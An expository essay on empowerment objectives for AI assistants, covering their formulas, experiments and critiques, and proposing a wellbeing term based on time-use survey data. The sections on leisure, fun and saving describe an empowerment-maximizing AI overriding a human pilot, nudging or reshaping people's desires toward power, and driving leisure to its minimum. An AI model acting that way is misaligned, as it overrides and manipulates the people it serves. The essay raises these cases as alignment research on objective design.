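# Adding a measure of experienced wellbeing to empowerment objectives so that leisure counts

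## Empowerment objectives and why they leave human goals out

An AI system that learns by trial and error needs an objective, a number it tries to maximize. For an assistant, the natural choice would be how well the person gets what they want, but nobody can give the system that number. An *empowerment objective* instead measures how much the person is able to bring about. The assistant tries to increase this without estimating which outcomes the person wants.

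An empowerment objective scores a situation by the options it leaves open, so it gives no credit for a pleasant evening that adds no options. One proposed repair is to add a *wellbeing term*, which measures how well a person's life or time is going, for instance with survey data on how people feel while they rest, play or see friends. Whether the repair is worth having depends on what empowerment measures and why researchers preferred it to guessing what people want.

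### Influence, measured in bits

Empowerment began as a drive for robots and simulated organisms. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) point out in *Keep Your Options Open* that a bacterium with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher rank in its group and a person with more money in the bank all have more options for what to do next. They wanted a single measure of these options that works for any body in any surroundings and doesn't depend on a task.

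The measure uses two quantities from information theory. *Mutual information* is how much, on average, learning one thing reveals about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If someone sets a working light switch to on or off with equal probability, looking at the lamp reveals the switch's position, so the mutual information between switch and lamp is one bit. Cutting the wire reduces it to zero. *Channel capacity* is the highest mutual information between a link's input and output that the sender can achieve by choosing how often to send each input.

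Empowerment treats the world as the link. A person's actions go in at one end and the later state of the world comes out at the other:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s) = \max_{p(a)} \left[ H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) \right]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $A$ is the action (or sequence of actions), $S'$ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over every possible way $p(a)$ of choosing actions. $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty. The bracket is therefore how varied the outcomes are minus how uncertain they remain once you know what the person did.

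*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when outcomes are fully predictable, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes a person can reach. In a corridor with eight doors that lead to eight different rooms, for example, the choice of door determines the room, so the subtracted part is zero. Entropy is highest when all eight rooms are equally likely, which makes the person's empowerment $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If two of the doors led to the same room, there would be only seven outcomes, and empowerment would be $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits.

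Empowerment is lower when a person's actions don't reliably determine the outcome. Suppose the eight doors come in four pairs, and a coin toss decides which of a pair's two rooms the person enters. The person could still end up in any of the eight rooms but controls only the choice of pair, so empowerment falls to 2 bits. Empowerment is zero when the person's actions have no effect on the outcome.

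Empowerment is the main example of an *option-counting metric*, meaning any measure that scores a situation by how many outcomes a person could reach from it. The score is computed for whichever way of choosing actions makes it highest, though the person need never act that way. The designer decides how many steps ahead to look. Salge and colleagues noted early on that an agent maximizing its own empowerment will not go to a state with few options, even if somebody wants it to.

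### Raising someone else's empowerment

An assistant can use the same quantity with one change, which is to compute it for the person and not for itself. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, gave an assistant the reward

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The first part of the assistant's objective covers general goals such as not bumping into things. The second is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and the coefficient $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets its weight. In one example, a robot operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C. Opening B and C raises the person's empowerment, but also opening A and D adds nothing. The robot can determine this without knowing where the person wants to go.

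The rival, and more obvious, approach is to infer what a person wants from what they do, and then help with that. Du and colleagues note that this can fail when the assistant's model of how people act is wrong, or when the person's real goal is not among the candidates the assistant considers. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) adds that people pursue their own goals imperfectly, do not always know what those goals are, and change them. It also cites evidence that a slightly wrong reward can lead to directly harmful behaviour, because the system applies its full capability to the wrong goal.

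These failures stem from the *specification problem*, the difficulty of writing down what people value accurately enough that a system optimizing the written version does what they want. One approach is to infer what people value, while empowerment objectives try to avoid the problem. An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment is *goal-agnostic*, meaning that it neither knows nor estimates what that person wants. It still needs a model of what the person can do and what would happen as a result.

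Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a small simulated grid. A person headed straight for a goal square, but blocks that only the assistant could move stood in the way. The assistant could see the person and the blocks but not the goal. It estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 possible runs and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end positions. In the hardest starting position, the person stood in the centre with a block on every side. The researchers ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

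| How the assistant decided | Goal reached | Mean steps, successful trials only |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers it from two candidates, true goal among them | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it from two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

In every failure, an assistant with a wrong or vague idea of the goal set a block down on the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue, so it never corrected itself. The empowerment assistant had no belief about the goal, so it could not fail by getting the goal wrong. But it took nearly twice as many steps as inference with a short, correct list of possible goals, and Du and colleagues themselves recommend inference when such a list is available.

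The result deserves some weight as a demonstration of how inference goes wrong, and less as evidence that empowerment is a good objective in general. A person boxed in on four sides needs a way out whatever the goal is, so in this test more options and more success were nearly the same thing. With the person starting in a corner, inference with the true goal missing already succeeded 92% of the time. Nor did the method scale well. Myers and colleagues later ran it on grids with more blocks and found that it did worse than an assistant moving at random. (Du and colleagues also tried a cheaper stand-in for empowerment with human players of a lunar-landing game.)

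### Two ways to change the measure

Myers and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to the maximum in the formula. An assistant has data on how a person does behave, not on how the person might behave under the most informative possible strategy. They therefore dropped the maximum and defined *effective empowerment* as the mutual information between a person's actions and future states under the person's actual behaviour, summed over time, with later moments counting for less. They also proved a link between this quantity and the person's reward, under strong assumptions.

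Effective empowerment cannot exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over a set of strategies that includes the person's actual behaviour. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same quantity as a lower bound for this reason. In the eight-door corridor, someone who always takes the third door has 3 bits of empowerment but zero bits of effective empowerment, because a choice that never varies carries no information.

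Researchers sometimes conflate empowerment with effective empowerment. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) explain effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, one of whom has a key, and hold that the key counts even if its owner chooses not to leave. That seems wrong by their own formula, because a key its owner never uses increases what the owner could do, which is empowerment, but does not change effective empowerment.

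In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied effective empowerment to coding assistants built on language models. They trained the assistant to fill in code that a language model can easily predict and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 participants, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained version with a cap on suggestion length. Participants accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained version's.

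The other change puts goals back in, though not anyone's actual goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that a count of reachable states has no clear connection to getting things one might want. Their measure of *goal-attainment power* starts from a wide set of goals that a person might conceivably have. For each goal $g$ it takes $C_g$, the chance that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it, marked down for delay. Then it combines the chances:

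$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1$$

If a person can attain any one of eight goals for certain, the sum is 8 and the power is 3 bits, the same as in the corridor. The exponent $\zeta$ gives more weight to outcomes the person can attain reliably. Heitzig and Potham consider 2 its natural value. With that value, two certain outcomes give $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, which makes four outcomes attainable with probability one half each, gives $\log_2 (4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}) = 0$ bits. Heitzig and Potham used this comparison to motivate the exponent in an earlier version of the measure, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025).

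Goal-attainment power calculates a person's chances of attaining a goal from a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. An assistant that maximizes plain empowerment would offer as long a menu as it could, but a very long menu lowers goal-attainment power because people start to pick the wrong item.

The assistant remains goal-agnostic in that it holds no belief about what this particular person wants. Heitzig and Potham justify this much as others do, on the grounds that goals change and behaviour is not enough to identify them. But someone still has to supply the set of possible goals. They suggest deriving it from what language models have learned about human goals in general, and they acknowledge that using a convenient but inaccurate set is one way the approach could fail.

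Leaving out a person's goals can greatly change what an empowerment objective favours. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant maximizing empowerment can reject an interface that lets a person attain every goal they might hold and choose one with broad influence over things that matter to none of those goals. Suppose one panel has ten switches that set the pattern of some blinking lights, and another has four buttons for the heating, the door, the kettle and the phone. The assistant would choose the lights, because their 1,024 patterns amount to 10 bits, while the four buttons provide only 2 bits if the person can press just one. Even in simulated random environments that excluded this kind of trap, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that the measures they compared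 agreed on the best state only about half the time.

### What "wellbeing" could mean

Goal-attainment power fixes the blinking lights. Like the other two measures, though, it is about what a person could do or get, and it contains nothing about how the person fares. Philosophers use *wellbeing*, or welfare, for what is good for a person in itself and not merely useful for getting something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the standard division into three kinds of theory, each of which would yield a different wellbeing term:

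- On a *hedonic* account, a person's life goes well to the extent that it feels good to them.
- On an *objective-list* account, certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy them or want them.
- On a *preference-based* account, which philosophers usually call a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want.

This three-part division goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification, but the three categories are enough to sort the proposals for a wellbeing term.

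A related distinction is between two kinds of utility. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad a stretch of time feels while a person lives it. *Decision utility* is the value that a person's choices imply, regardless of how the chosen thing feels. If someone plays a phone game every evening but feels flat throughout, the game has high decision utility and little experienced utility for them. A hedonic term therefore needs data on how the experience feels, while a preference-based term can rely on choices alone.

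Much of leisure is *autotelic activity*, activity that people do for its own sake, such as play. Psychologists call the motivation for it intrinsic. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) quotes Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's definition of intrinsic motivation as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence", then offers empowerment as a form of it for machines. Empowerment fits in one respect, since it needs no reward from outside. But its formula measures only what an agent's actions could change later and has no term for satisfaction.

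## Why an option count gives leisure no credit

Empowerment has no term for how the present moment feels, so two evenings that leave a person with the same later options get the same score, even if the person enjoys one and is bored throughout the other.

On Thursday morning, an option count includes dinner with friends that night as one of the outcomes the person could reach. But the dinner counts exactly as much as any other outcome, such as spending the evening in a car park, and it counts whether or not the person ever goes. Going earns no further credit, and it uses up time, money and energy that could have kept other options open.

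### A course or a dinner

In a hypothetical case with predictable outcomes, a person has Thursday evening free, and an assistant scores each way of spending it by how many end states the person could reach by the end of the month. Whatever the person does on Thursday, they will have five yes-or-no decisions to make, such as whether to move flat or book a trip, which gives $2^5 = 32$ end states. An evening course in bookkeeping would add a sixth decision, whether to take on a local shop's accounts, while dinner with friends would add none.

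$$\text{course: } \log_2 64 = 6 \text{ bits} \qquad \text{dinner: } \log_2 32 = 5 \text{ bits}$$

The assistant favours the course by one bit. The calculation doesn't include the quality of the dinner, so the gap is the same whether the dinner is mediocre or the best evening of the year. A miserable evening that left 33 end states open would score about 5.04 bits, more than any dinner.

How strongly the assistant favours the course over the dinner depends on how strictly it maximizes. Heitzig and Potham advise against strict maximization, partly because any measure of power will miss something important. Their assistant chooses at random, with odds that favour higher scores. If the one-bit gap carried over into their long-term measure, the assistant would back the course $2^{\beta}$ times as often as the dinner, where $\beta$ sets the strictness. That is twice as often at $\beta = 1$ and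 32 times as often at $\beta = 5$. The assistant would still sometimes back the dinner, but how enjoyable the dinner was would not affect how often.

Switching to effective empowerment doesn't help, since a weekly dinner that the person never misses contributes zero bits.

Goal-attainment power comes slightly closer to counting leisure, since dinner with friends can be one of the possible goals and the formula gives a goal full credit once the person attains it. But a goal that the person is sure to attain one step from now already gets nearly full credit. With 32 such goals, a discount of 0.99 per step and the exponent of 2 that Heitzig and Potham prefer, sitting down to dinner raises the person's power by about a thousandth of a bit, assuming the other goals stay within reach. Attaining any other goal would raise it by the same amount, because under one of their axioms power depends only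 on the spread of attainment chances, not on which goals they belong to.

### How zero credit becomes a cost

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why optimizing an objective that ignores leisure will often reduce leisure. In the paper's model, the world consists of several attributes, and a person values having more of each. The attributes all draw on shared resources, and each has a minimum level. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of the attributes and maximizes that objective as far as it can.

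Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Suppose leisure is omitted and is still above its minimum. The robot could then reduce leisure slightly and use the freed resources for something its objective does include. That would raise its score, so the process had not settled. By this reasoning, an assistant with five free evenings a week to fill would end up filling all five with courses because they raise its score, even if its objective doesn't penalize leisure.

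Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this alone may do no harm, since an attribute's floor might be perfectly tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit, meaning that whatever level of wellbeing one names, the robot eventually takes the person below it:

- The set of states that are both feasible and at least that good is compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
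- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

Diminishing returns satisfy the compactness condition if the returns shrink towards zero as any one attribute grows, given some technical assumptions about how values and costs add up.

That seems a fair description of both options and leisure. Adding a sixty-fifth end state matters less than adding a second, and a tenth evening off in a row matters less than the first. The floor is more doubtful. Hours of leisure cannot fall below zero, and many people get through a month with none, so the loss may be bounded. If the omitted attribute is how the person feels in general, it can fall much further.

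Two other features of the model limit what it shows about assistants. First, the robot changes the world by itself, whereas a person can ignore the calendar entry and go to dinner. Second, the robot goes all the way to its optimum, even though stopping earlier can give a better result. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a system ranks online content for advertising revenue and engagement quality, leaving out diversity and community wellbeing. Total value rises at first and falls only as the system keeps optimizing. The same happens with any other pair of attributes in the objective. So an objective that is useful in a weak assistant could become harmful as the assistant gets stronger.

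The model also assumes that more of one attribute always leaves less for the others. This is sometimes false for leisure, because an hour's rest can increase what a tired person can do the next day.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the loss. In one, the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain. In the other, the person keeps revising the objective to include whatever matters most at the time, and the robot wastes nothing and doesn't move too fast. Holding leisure constant still requires a measure of leisure, however, and it would leave an overworked person with no more leisure than before.

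### Leisure as an investment

A defender of empowerment can reply that the assistant in the constructed case is short-sighted. Suppose it looks a year ahead, and the dinner keeps up a friendship that would otherwise lapse. The friend could later lend the person a van, or a spare room in another city. These two extra yes-or-no choices bring the dinner to 7 bits against the course's 6, so the assistant now favours the dinner. Rest can likewise earn credit by restoring energy, and play by building skills.

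Yang and colleagues trace a more general form of this defence to work by Alexander Turner and others, which suggests that most reward functions favour keeping future choices open. If so, an assistant that adds options would usually be helping with whatever the person wants, including leisure.

Myers and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about effective empowerment, $\mathcal{E}$. Their Theorem 3.1 is

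$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\, \mathcal{J}_\gamma$$

Here $\mathcal{J}$ is the reward the person obtains, averaged over all the reward functions they might have. The constant $e$ is about 2.718, and $\beta$ now measures how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones. The proof assumes that the person makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. The discount factor $\gamma$ also has to be close enough to 1, which means looking far enough ahead. Rearranging the inequality shows that the average reward is at least $(e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$, so an assistant that quadruples effective empowerment doubles this guaranteed minimum. The average reward can still fall if it was well above the minimum.

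The theorem rests on two main assumptions, and tastes for leisure fit neither very well.

**Rewards are spread uniformly over states.** Myers and colleagues assume that, up to a shift and a change of scale, a fixed total of reward is divided among the states, with every division equally likely. No state is more likely than any other to be one that people enjoy. If 50 out of 1,000 states are evenings with friends, nearly everyone would get close to 5% of their reward from those evenings, and almost nobody would get more than 8%. Someone who gets half the joy in their life from friends is effectively impossible under this assumption. Real tastes cluster on food, company, rest and a few other things, and most people would get little enjoyment from the car park.

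The assumption that every state is reachable means that, given enough time, some way of acting leads to each state with a probability above zero. This is roughly true of recurring leisure, such as a weekly quiz night, where missing one week matters little, but it is false of leisure that can happen only once, such as a friend's leaving party or the summer when a child is four.

A long horizon is also a problem because it gives the present little weight. In a discounted sum, the current step carries a share of $1 - \gamma$ of the total weight, which is 1% when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and 0.1% when it is 0.999. Giving up tonight's leisure therefore barely lowers the total. The assistant will face the same choice tomorrow and can give up that evening for the same reason.

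In practice, people with more options may still enjoy themselves more, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for people with ordinary tastes. The experiments don't settle the matter either. Myers and colleagues tested their method only with simulated people, who had a square to reach or a dish to cook. Ellis and colleagues later studied coding assistants with real people, but only while they were working.

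Myers and colleagues themselves warn that some goals close off others. In their example, a family that has a child can choose among far fewer holiday destinations, and the researchers don't want an assistant to obstruct people from having children for that reason. A defender of the option count could lengthen the time horizon again and include the options that a grown-up child brings, but that would be a strange reason to approve of having the child. The option count also treats holidays only as places the family could go, so it gives a holiday that the family takes and enjoys no more credit than it gives the child.

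### The argument over fun

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) argued that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and can simply empower people. One objection he anticipated was that such an AI would try to make people less interested in socializing, video games and "fun in general", and he began his answer with "Yes and no."

Cannell thought that human minds could eventually become what limits human empowerment, and that the AI would then want to change them. Even before that, a few well-chosen words to nudge people towards greater future empowerment would be an easy gain. But Cannell also thought that such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest, and that it would usually be easier for the AI to do the hard work itself. Much of fun also seems related to empowerment, since popular kinds of video game plainly exploit the pleasure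 of gaining control. Cannell therefore doubted that fun, at least in moderation, is a waste by the AI's standard.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, commented on Cannell's essay that the link between fun and empowerment could mean two things. People might be born wanting empowerment and learn that fun is a way to get it, or evolution might have given them an innate desire for fun because it tended to leave their ancestors more empowered. Byrnes rejected the first explanation because people and animals play long before they could know that play is useful. He argued that people want fun as an end in itself, so an AI with an empowerment objective would pursue something different for them from what they want for themselves. Cannell mostly accepted the evolutionary account.

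If evolution built the desire for fun as a rough guide to empowerment, the two will agree in the kind of world where that desire evolved but may diverge elsewhere. Byrnes argued in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022) that an AI that was very good at raising empowerment would find the places where it conflicts with fun, beauty and friendship, and would choose empowerment there. Byrnes's example is a future system of automated contracts that handles cooperation better than trust between friends does. People without any feelings of friendship might be more empowered under such a system, but Byrnes would still consider it a bad outcome.

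Cannell answered that any workable scheme must limit how far the AI may change people, and that a learned model of what people value could cover the short term. Both may be good ideas, but each adds something to the objective that an option count lacks.

### Saving and spending

The other half of the dispute was about when people get to use their options. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, objected that an AI designed only to make a person powerful has a reason to oppose whatever the person wants the power for, because using power depletes it. Cannell largely agreed about the direction of the effect. He wrote that an AI that optimized purely for empowerment would always favour the long-term gain of keeping $100 over spending it on a nice meal. He also pointed out that people face the same conflict between spending and saving without any AI.

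People do eventually spend their power, but Byrnes observed that an AI that always wants a person to be empowered later never wants them to be empowered now, because they might use that power up. At each date the AI would rather wait, so "later" never arrives. In the constructed case, the assistant favours the course this Thursday and will favour another course next Thursday.

Cannell suggested having the AI maximize people's empowerment at a fixed date, such as 2048, so that it has no reason to mind how they spend it afterward. Byrnes agreed that this removes the specific problem. It only partly helps leisure, because the AI still has reason to get people to save rather than relax every evening before 2048. Cannell also proposed matching the AI's discount rate to the person's own, but a shorter horizon weakens the argument that empowerment serves all goals. Stephen Zhao, who had considered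 a research project on human empowerment, doubted that anyone could choose the horizon well, since one that is too short makes the AI myopic and one that is too long leads it to get the person to hoard.

Zhao's main objection was that people sometimes want to "commit to a decision and its associated consequences" even though this leaves them with fewer options. Zhao gave the examples of tourists who go deep under the ocean in a submarine and protesters who volunteer to be tied to a tree. Zhao cited as evidence a lunar-landing game used by Du and colleagues. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the assistant tended to override the human pilot and hover, because a craft has fewer options on the ground than in the air.

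Cannell attributes the hovering to the game being short, and argues that landing would be the empowering choice if fuel were limited and there were years of work to do on the ground. This is a good reply for landings because something valuable comes after touchdown, but a commitment that people make for its own sake need not lead to anything further.

Byrnes raised a related worry about an assistant that changes the person instead of their circumstances. An AI could spend Monday gathering resources and hand them over on Tuesday, or it could spend Monday making the person want power more, so that they gather more for themselves from Tuesday on. Byrnes couldn't see how the formula would distinguish the good case from the bad one. Cannell thought a superhuman AI would find it more effective to produce the wealth directly. That is plausible, but an ordinary scheduling or coaching assistant cannot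 make its user rich, and talking them out of dinners may be one of the few ways it can increase their power.

### Leisure that pays and leisure that doesn't

Cannell's reply about the submarine helps separate leisure that earns credit from leisure that doesn't. He wrote that the tourists are converting one kind of empowerment into another, because they exchange money for knowledge and a great story to tell. Money spent on an outing with friends is mostly a conversion too. But he accepted that some choices really do trade options for pleasure, such as eating an expensive meal at home alone.

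Looking out of a window is a harder case. Byrnes imagined a river view that a person has had for three years, where no boat or animal ever appears, and put its information value at roughly zero. Cannell put it well above zero, because the light and weather keep changing and the view suggests a landscape one could go out and explore. They were discussing why people like such views and did not resolve the disagreement, but whether an option count gives the view any credit would depend on who is right. The table also includes two constructed cases, the nap and the football.

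| Way of spending time | What it leaves behind | Credit from an option count |
|---|---|---|
| Nap before a long drive | Energy | Yes, until more sleep adds nothing |
| Weekly football | Fitness and contacts | Yes, even if the player hates it |
| Submarine trip | A story and some knowledge, less the fare | Perhaps |
| Expensive meal alone at home | Less money | None, and the cost counts against it |
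| Familiar view of a river | Little or nothing | None, unless the view is informative |

An option count credits leisure only for increasing what a person can do later, so the credit stops when that effect does. Suppose a first hour of rest adds 0.3 bits to what a tired person can do tomorrow, a second hour adds 0.05, and an hour of study adds 0.1. The assistant will recommend one hour of rest and then study, however pleasant a second hour of rest would be. If a cup of coffee has the same effect as rest in five minutes, the assistant will recommend coffee instead. Two people who gain the same fitness from a football match get the same credit, even if one loves the game and the other plays because a doctor advised it.

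The by-products also need time to increase a person's options. Cannell notes that empowerment falls towards zero as death approaches, because less future is left to influence. For someone with a few weeks to live, an afternoon of cards with an old friend scores almost nothing on this measure, as does anything else the assistant could arrange.

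## How time-use surveys and the Day Reconstruction Method score activities

A wellbeing term can credit dinner with friends for being enjoyable only if it has a number for how the dinner feels. Psychologists and economists have collected such numbers for decades by asking people what they did and how they felt while doing it. Their surveys cover most of the activities an assistant might plan for someone's evening.

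### Asking during the day or the day after

*Experience sampling* is the most direct method. Participants carry a handheld computer that prompts them several times a day. At each prompt they record where they are, what they were just doing and whom they were with, and rate how strongly they feel each emotion on a list. The method relies almost not at all on memory, so researchers use it as the standard for checking other methods. But it is expensive, it interrupts people all day, and the prompts usually miss activities as short as a ten-minute phone call.

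Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004), in *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience*, introduced the *Day Reconstruction Method* (DRM) to get similar information from a single questionnaire. Respondents do four things, in this order:

1. They answer questions about their satisfaction with life, before recalling the day can colour their answers.
2. They divide the previous day into episodes, like scenes in a film, and give each a short name and rough start and end times. They keep this diary, so they can be frank in it.
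3. For each episode, they report what they were doing (from a list of 16 activities), where they were and whom they were with.
4. They rate twelve feelings in each episode from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much").

Three of the twelve feelings are positive (happy, warm or friendly, enjoying myself) and six are negative (frustrated, depressed, hassled, angry, worried, criticized). The other three are competent, impatient and tired. Respondents fill in the diary before giving ratings because it reminds them of particular events. Someone who has just recalled driving home behind a slow lorry at six o'clock is more likely to report how that drive felt than how they think commuting feels in general.

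The DRM takes 45 to 75 minutes, which is too long for most national surveys. Krueger (2007), in *Are We Having More Fun Yet?*, used a shorter telephone version, the Princeton Affect and Time Survey. Gallup interviewed 3,982 people in the United States in the summer of 2006, with a response rate of 37%. Respondents described the whole previous day, but a computer then picked only three episodes, with longer ones more likely to be picked. They rated how happy, interested, tired, stressed and sad they had been, and how much pain they had felt, during a random 15 minutes of each episode.

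The American Time Use Survey, the US government's record of how people spend their days, adopted much the same design for an occasional wellbeing module. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Well-Being Module Microdata Files* cover 2010, 2012, 2013 and March to December 2021. The module leaves out "interested" and asks how meaningful each activity was. Bone, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of transient experiential wellbeing across health enhancing behaviours*, pooled all four rounds, covering 41,467 people. They report that until March 2013 an error usually excluded the last eligible activity of the day, often television, and that the survey's weights have to correct for this. They also report that the response rate fell from 56.9% in 2010 to 39.4% in 2021.

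### Two ways to score a day

*Net affect* is the average of the positive ratings in an episode minus the average of the negative ones. For a whole day, each episode counts in proportion to its length. If episode $j$ lasts $h_j$ hours and has net affect $n_j$, then

$$\text{net affect} = \frac{\sum_j h_j\, n_j}{\sum_j h_j}$$

The *U-index* (for "unpleasant") is the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is a negative one. Let $I_j$ be 1 if the highest negative rating in the episode is above the highest positive rating, and 0 otherwise. Then

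$$U = \frac{\sum_j h_j\, I_j}{\sum_j h_j}$$

A group's U-index is the average of its members' U-indices.

Net affect and the U-index can disagree about an episode. Suppose someone waiting for a medical result has lunch with a friend and rates all three positive feelings 4, worry 5 and the other five negative feelings 0. Net affect is $4 - 5/6$, or about 3.2, which is fairly pleasant, but the U-index counts the whole hour as unpleasant because worry was the strongest feeling.

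Net affect is calculated from the size of the ratings, so it depends on how each person uses the scale. Suppose two people feel exactly the same at a party. One rates happiness 6 and stress 2. The other compresses all ratings into the range from 2 to 4, and so rates happiness 4 and stress about 2.7. Based on these two feelings alone, net affect is 4 for the first person and about 1.3 for the second. But both rate happiness above stress, so the U-index scores the party the same for both. *National Time Accounting* (Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues, 2009) shows that the U-index is unaffected by any stretching or squeezing of the scale that keeps the ratings in order, provided the person applies it to good and bad feelings alike.

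The ranking is also robust to some features of questionnaires, such as the order of questions. In the Princeton survey, average happiness was 4.35 when interviewers asked about it first and 3.99 when they asked about it last, but the order made no significant difference to the U-index.

A drawback of the U-index is that it ignores intensity. Krueger and colleagues compare it to a poverty rate, which doesn't show how poor the poor are. It also misses differences in how enjoyable leisure is, so an evening with happiness rated 3 and no bad feelings gets the same score as the best evening of the year. A wellbeing term built on the U-index would reward an assistant for keeping people out of bad moods but not for making a pleasant evening better.

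### An hour moved from commuting to friends

The following example is hypothetical, but its ratings are averages from the first large DRM study, as reported in Kahneman and Krueger (2006), *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being*. A person who is awake for 16 hours a day and commutes for an hour each way moves closer to work. This halves both journeys, and they spend the hour saved with friends.

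| Activity | Net affect | U-index | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning commute | 2.09 | 28.7% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Work | 2.68 | 21.1% | 7 | 7 |
| Lunch | 3.91 | 7.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Evening commute | 2.77 | 20.9% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cooking | 3.27 | 13.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Dinner | 3.94 | 7.4% | 1 | 1 |
| Housework | 2.99 | 16.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Television | 3.65 | 9.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Socializing after work | 4.15 | 7.3% | 1 | 2 |

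Multiplying each rating by its hours, adding up and dividing by 16 gives

$$\text{net affect: } \frac{49.18}{16} = 3.07 \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{50.90}{16} = 3.18$$

$$\text{U-index: } \frac{2.687}{16} = 16.8\% \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{2.512}{16} = 15.7\%$$

If the extra hour with friends feels like the average one, the move raises the day's net affect by about 0.11 points and removes about ten minutes of unpleasant time. The change looks small because it affects only one hour in sixteen. Within that hour, net affect rises by 1.72 points, which is most of the gap between the worst and best activities in the table.

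### Which activities come out on top

The ratings in that table come from 909 employed women in Texas, all of whom had worked on the day they described. Some were drawn at random from driving-licence holders, and the rest were nurses, teachers and telemarketers. Each woman listed about 14 episodes. Intimate relations had the highest net affect, 4.83, followed by socializing after work, relaxing (3.96) and meals. Child care tied with housework at 2.99. The morning commute had the lowest net affect, but good feelings were still much stronger than bad ones on average.

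How people felt during an activity also depended on who they were with and on their own state, such as how well they had slept. Kahneman and Krueger found that commuting with someone else raised net affect to the average for the whole day. The gap in enjoyment at home between women who slept very well and those who slept very badly was 56% as large as the gap between relaxing with friends and commuting to work. An assistant that knew only each activity's average would miss these differences and, for example, score dinner the same after a sleepless night as on any other day.

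The Princeton survey included men and people without jobs. Its net affect score is based on different feelings from the Texas version, so the net affect scores aren't comparable, but both surveys measured happiness on the same scale. The Texas column uses only the randomly drawn part of the Texas sample.

| Activity | Happiness, Texas women | Happiness, Princeton survey |
|---|---|---|
| Exercising | 4.77 | 5.09 |
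| Prayer or worship | 4.56 | 4.97 |
| Relaxing | 4.55 | 4.49 |
| Socializing | 4.48 | 4.74 |
| Eating | 4.43 | 4.57 |
| Television | 4.32 | 3.91 |
| Preparing food | 4.27 | 4.25 |
| Housework | 4.10 | 3.77 |
| Child care | 4.06 | 4.59 |
| Shopping | 4.00 | 4.11 |
| On the phone | 4.00 | 4.47 |
| Computer | 3.94 | 4.06 |
| Commuting | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Working | 3.74 | 3.82 |

The top and bottom of the list change little. In the middle, child care rises from 9th to 4th, while television falls from 6th to 11th and housework from 8th to last.

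Part of the trouble with child care may be that it covers several activities. Krueger's finer list gives playing with children a net affect of 4.81, level with listening to music and above every other common activity. General care of older children gets 3.55, other child care 3.08, and television 2.94. The scores for play and music come from only 40 and 22 episodes, compared with 1,946 for television, so their exact order means little. Play's high score is still notable because play is done for its own sake, and an option count credits such activities only for their by-products.

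Exercise might score high only because cheerful people exercise more. Krueger checked for this kind of effect by comparing each person's episodes only with that person's other episodes. Across activities, the new scores correlated 0.92 with the original ones when common activities counted for more, and 0.72 when all activities counted equally. So differences between people don't explain most of the ranking, at least for common activities. Krueger says explicitly that this doesn't justify causal claims about how anyone should spend their time.

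The 2021 round of the government survey shows the same broad order. FlowingData's *When Americans Are Happiest* (2023) charted average happiness during the survey's fifty most common activities from age 20 to 70. Across those ages, work stayed near the bottom and socializing near the top.

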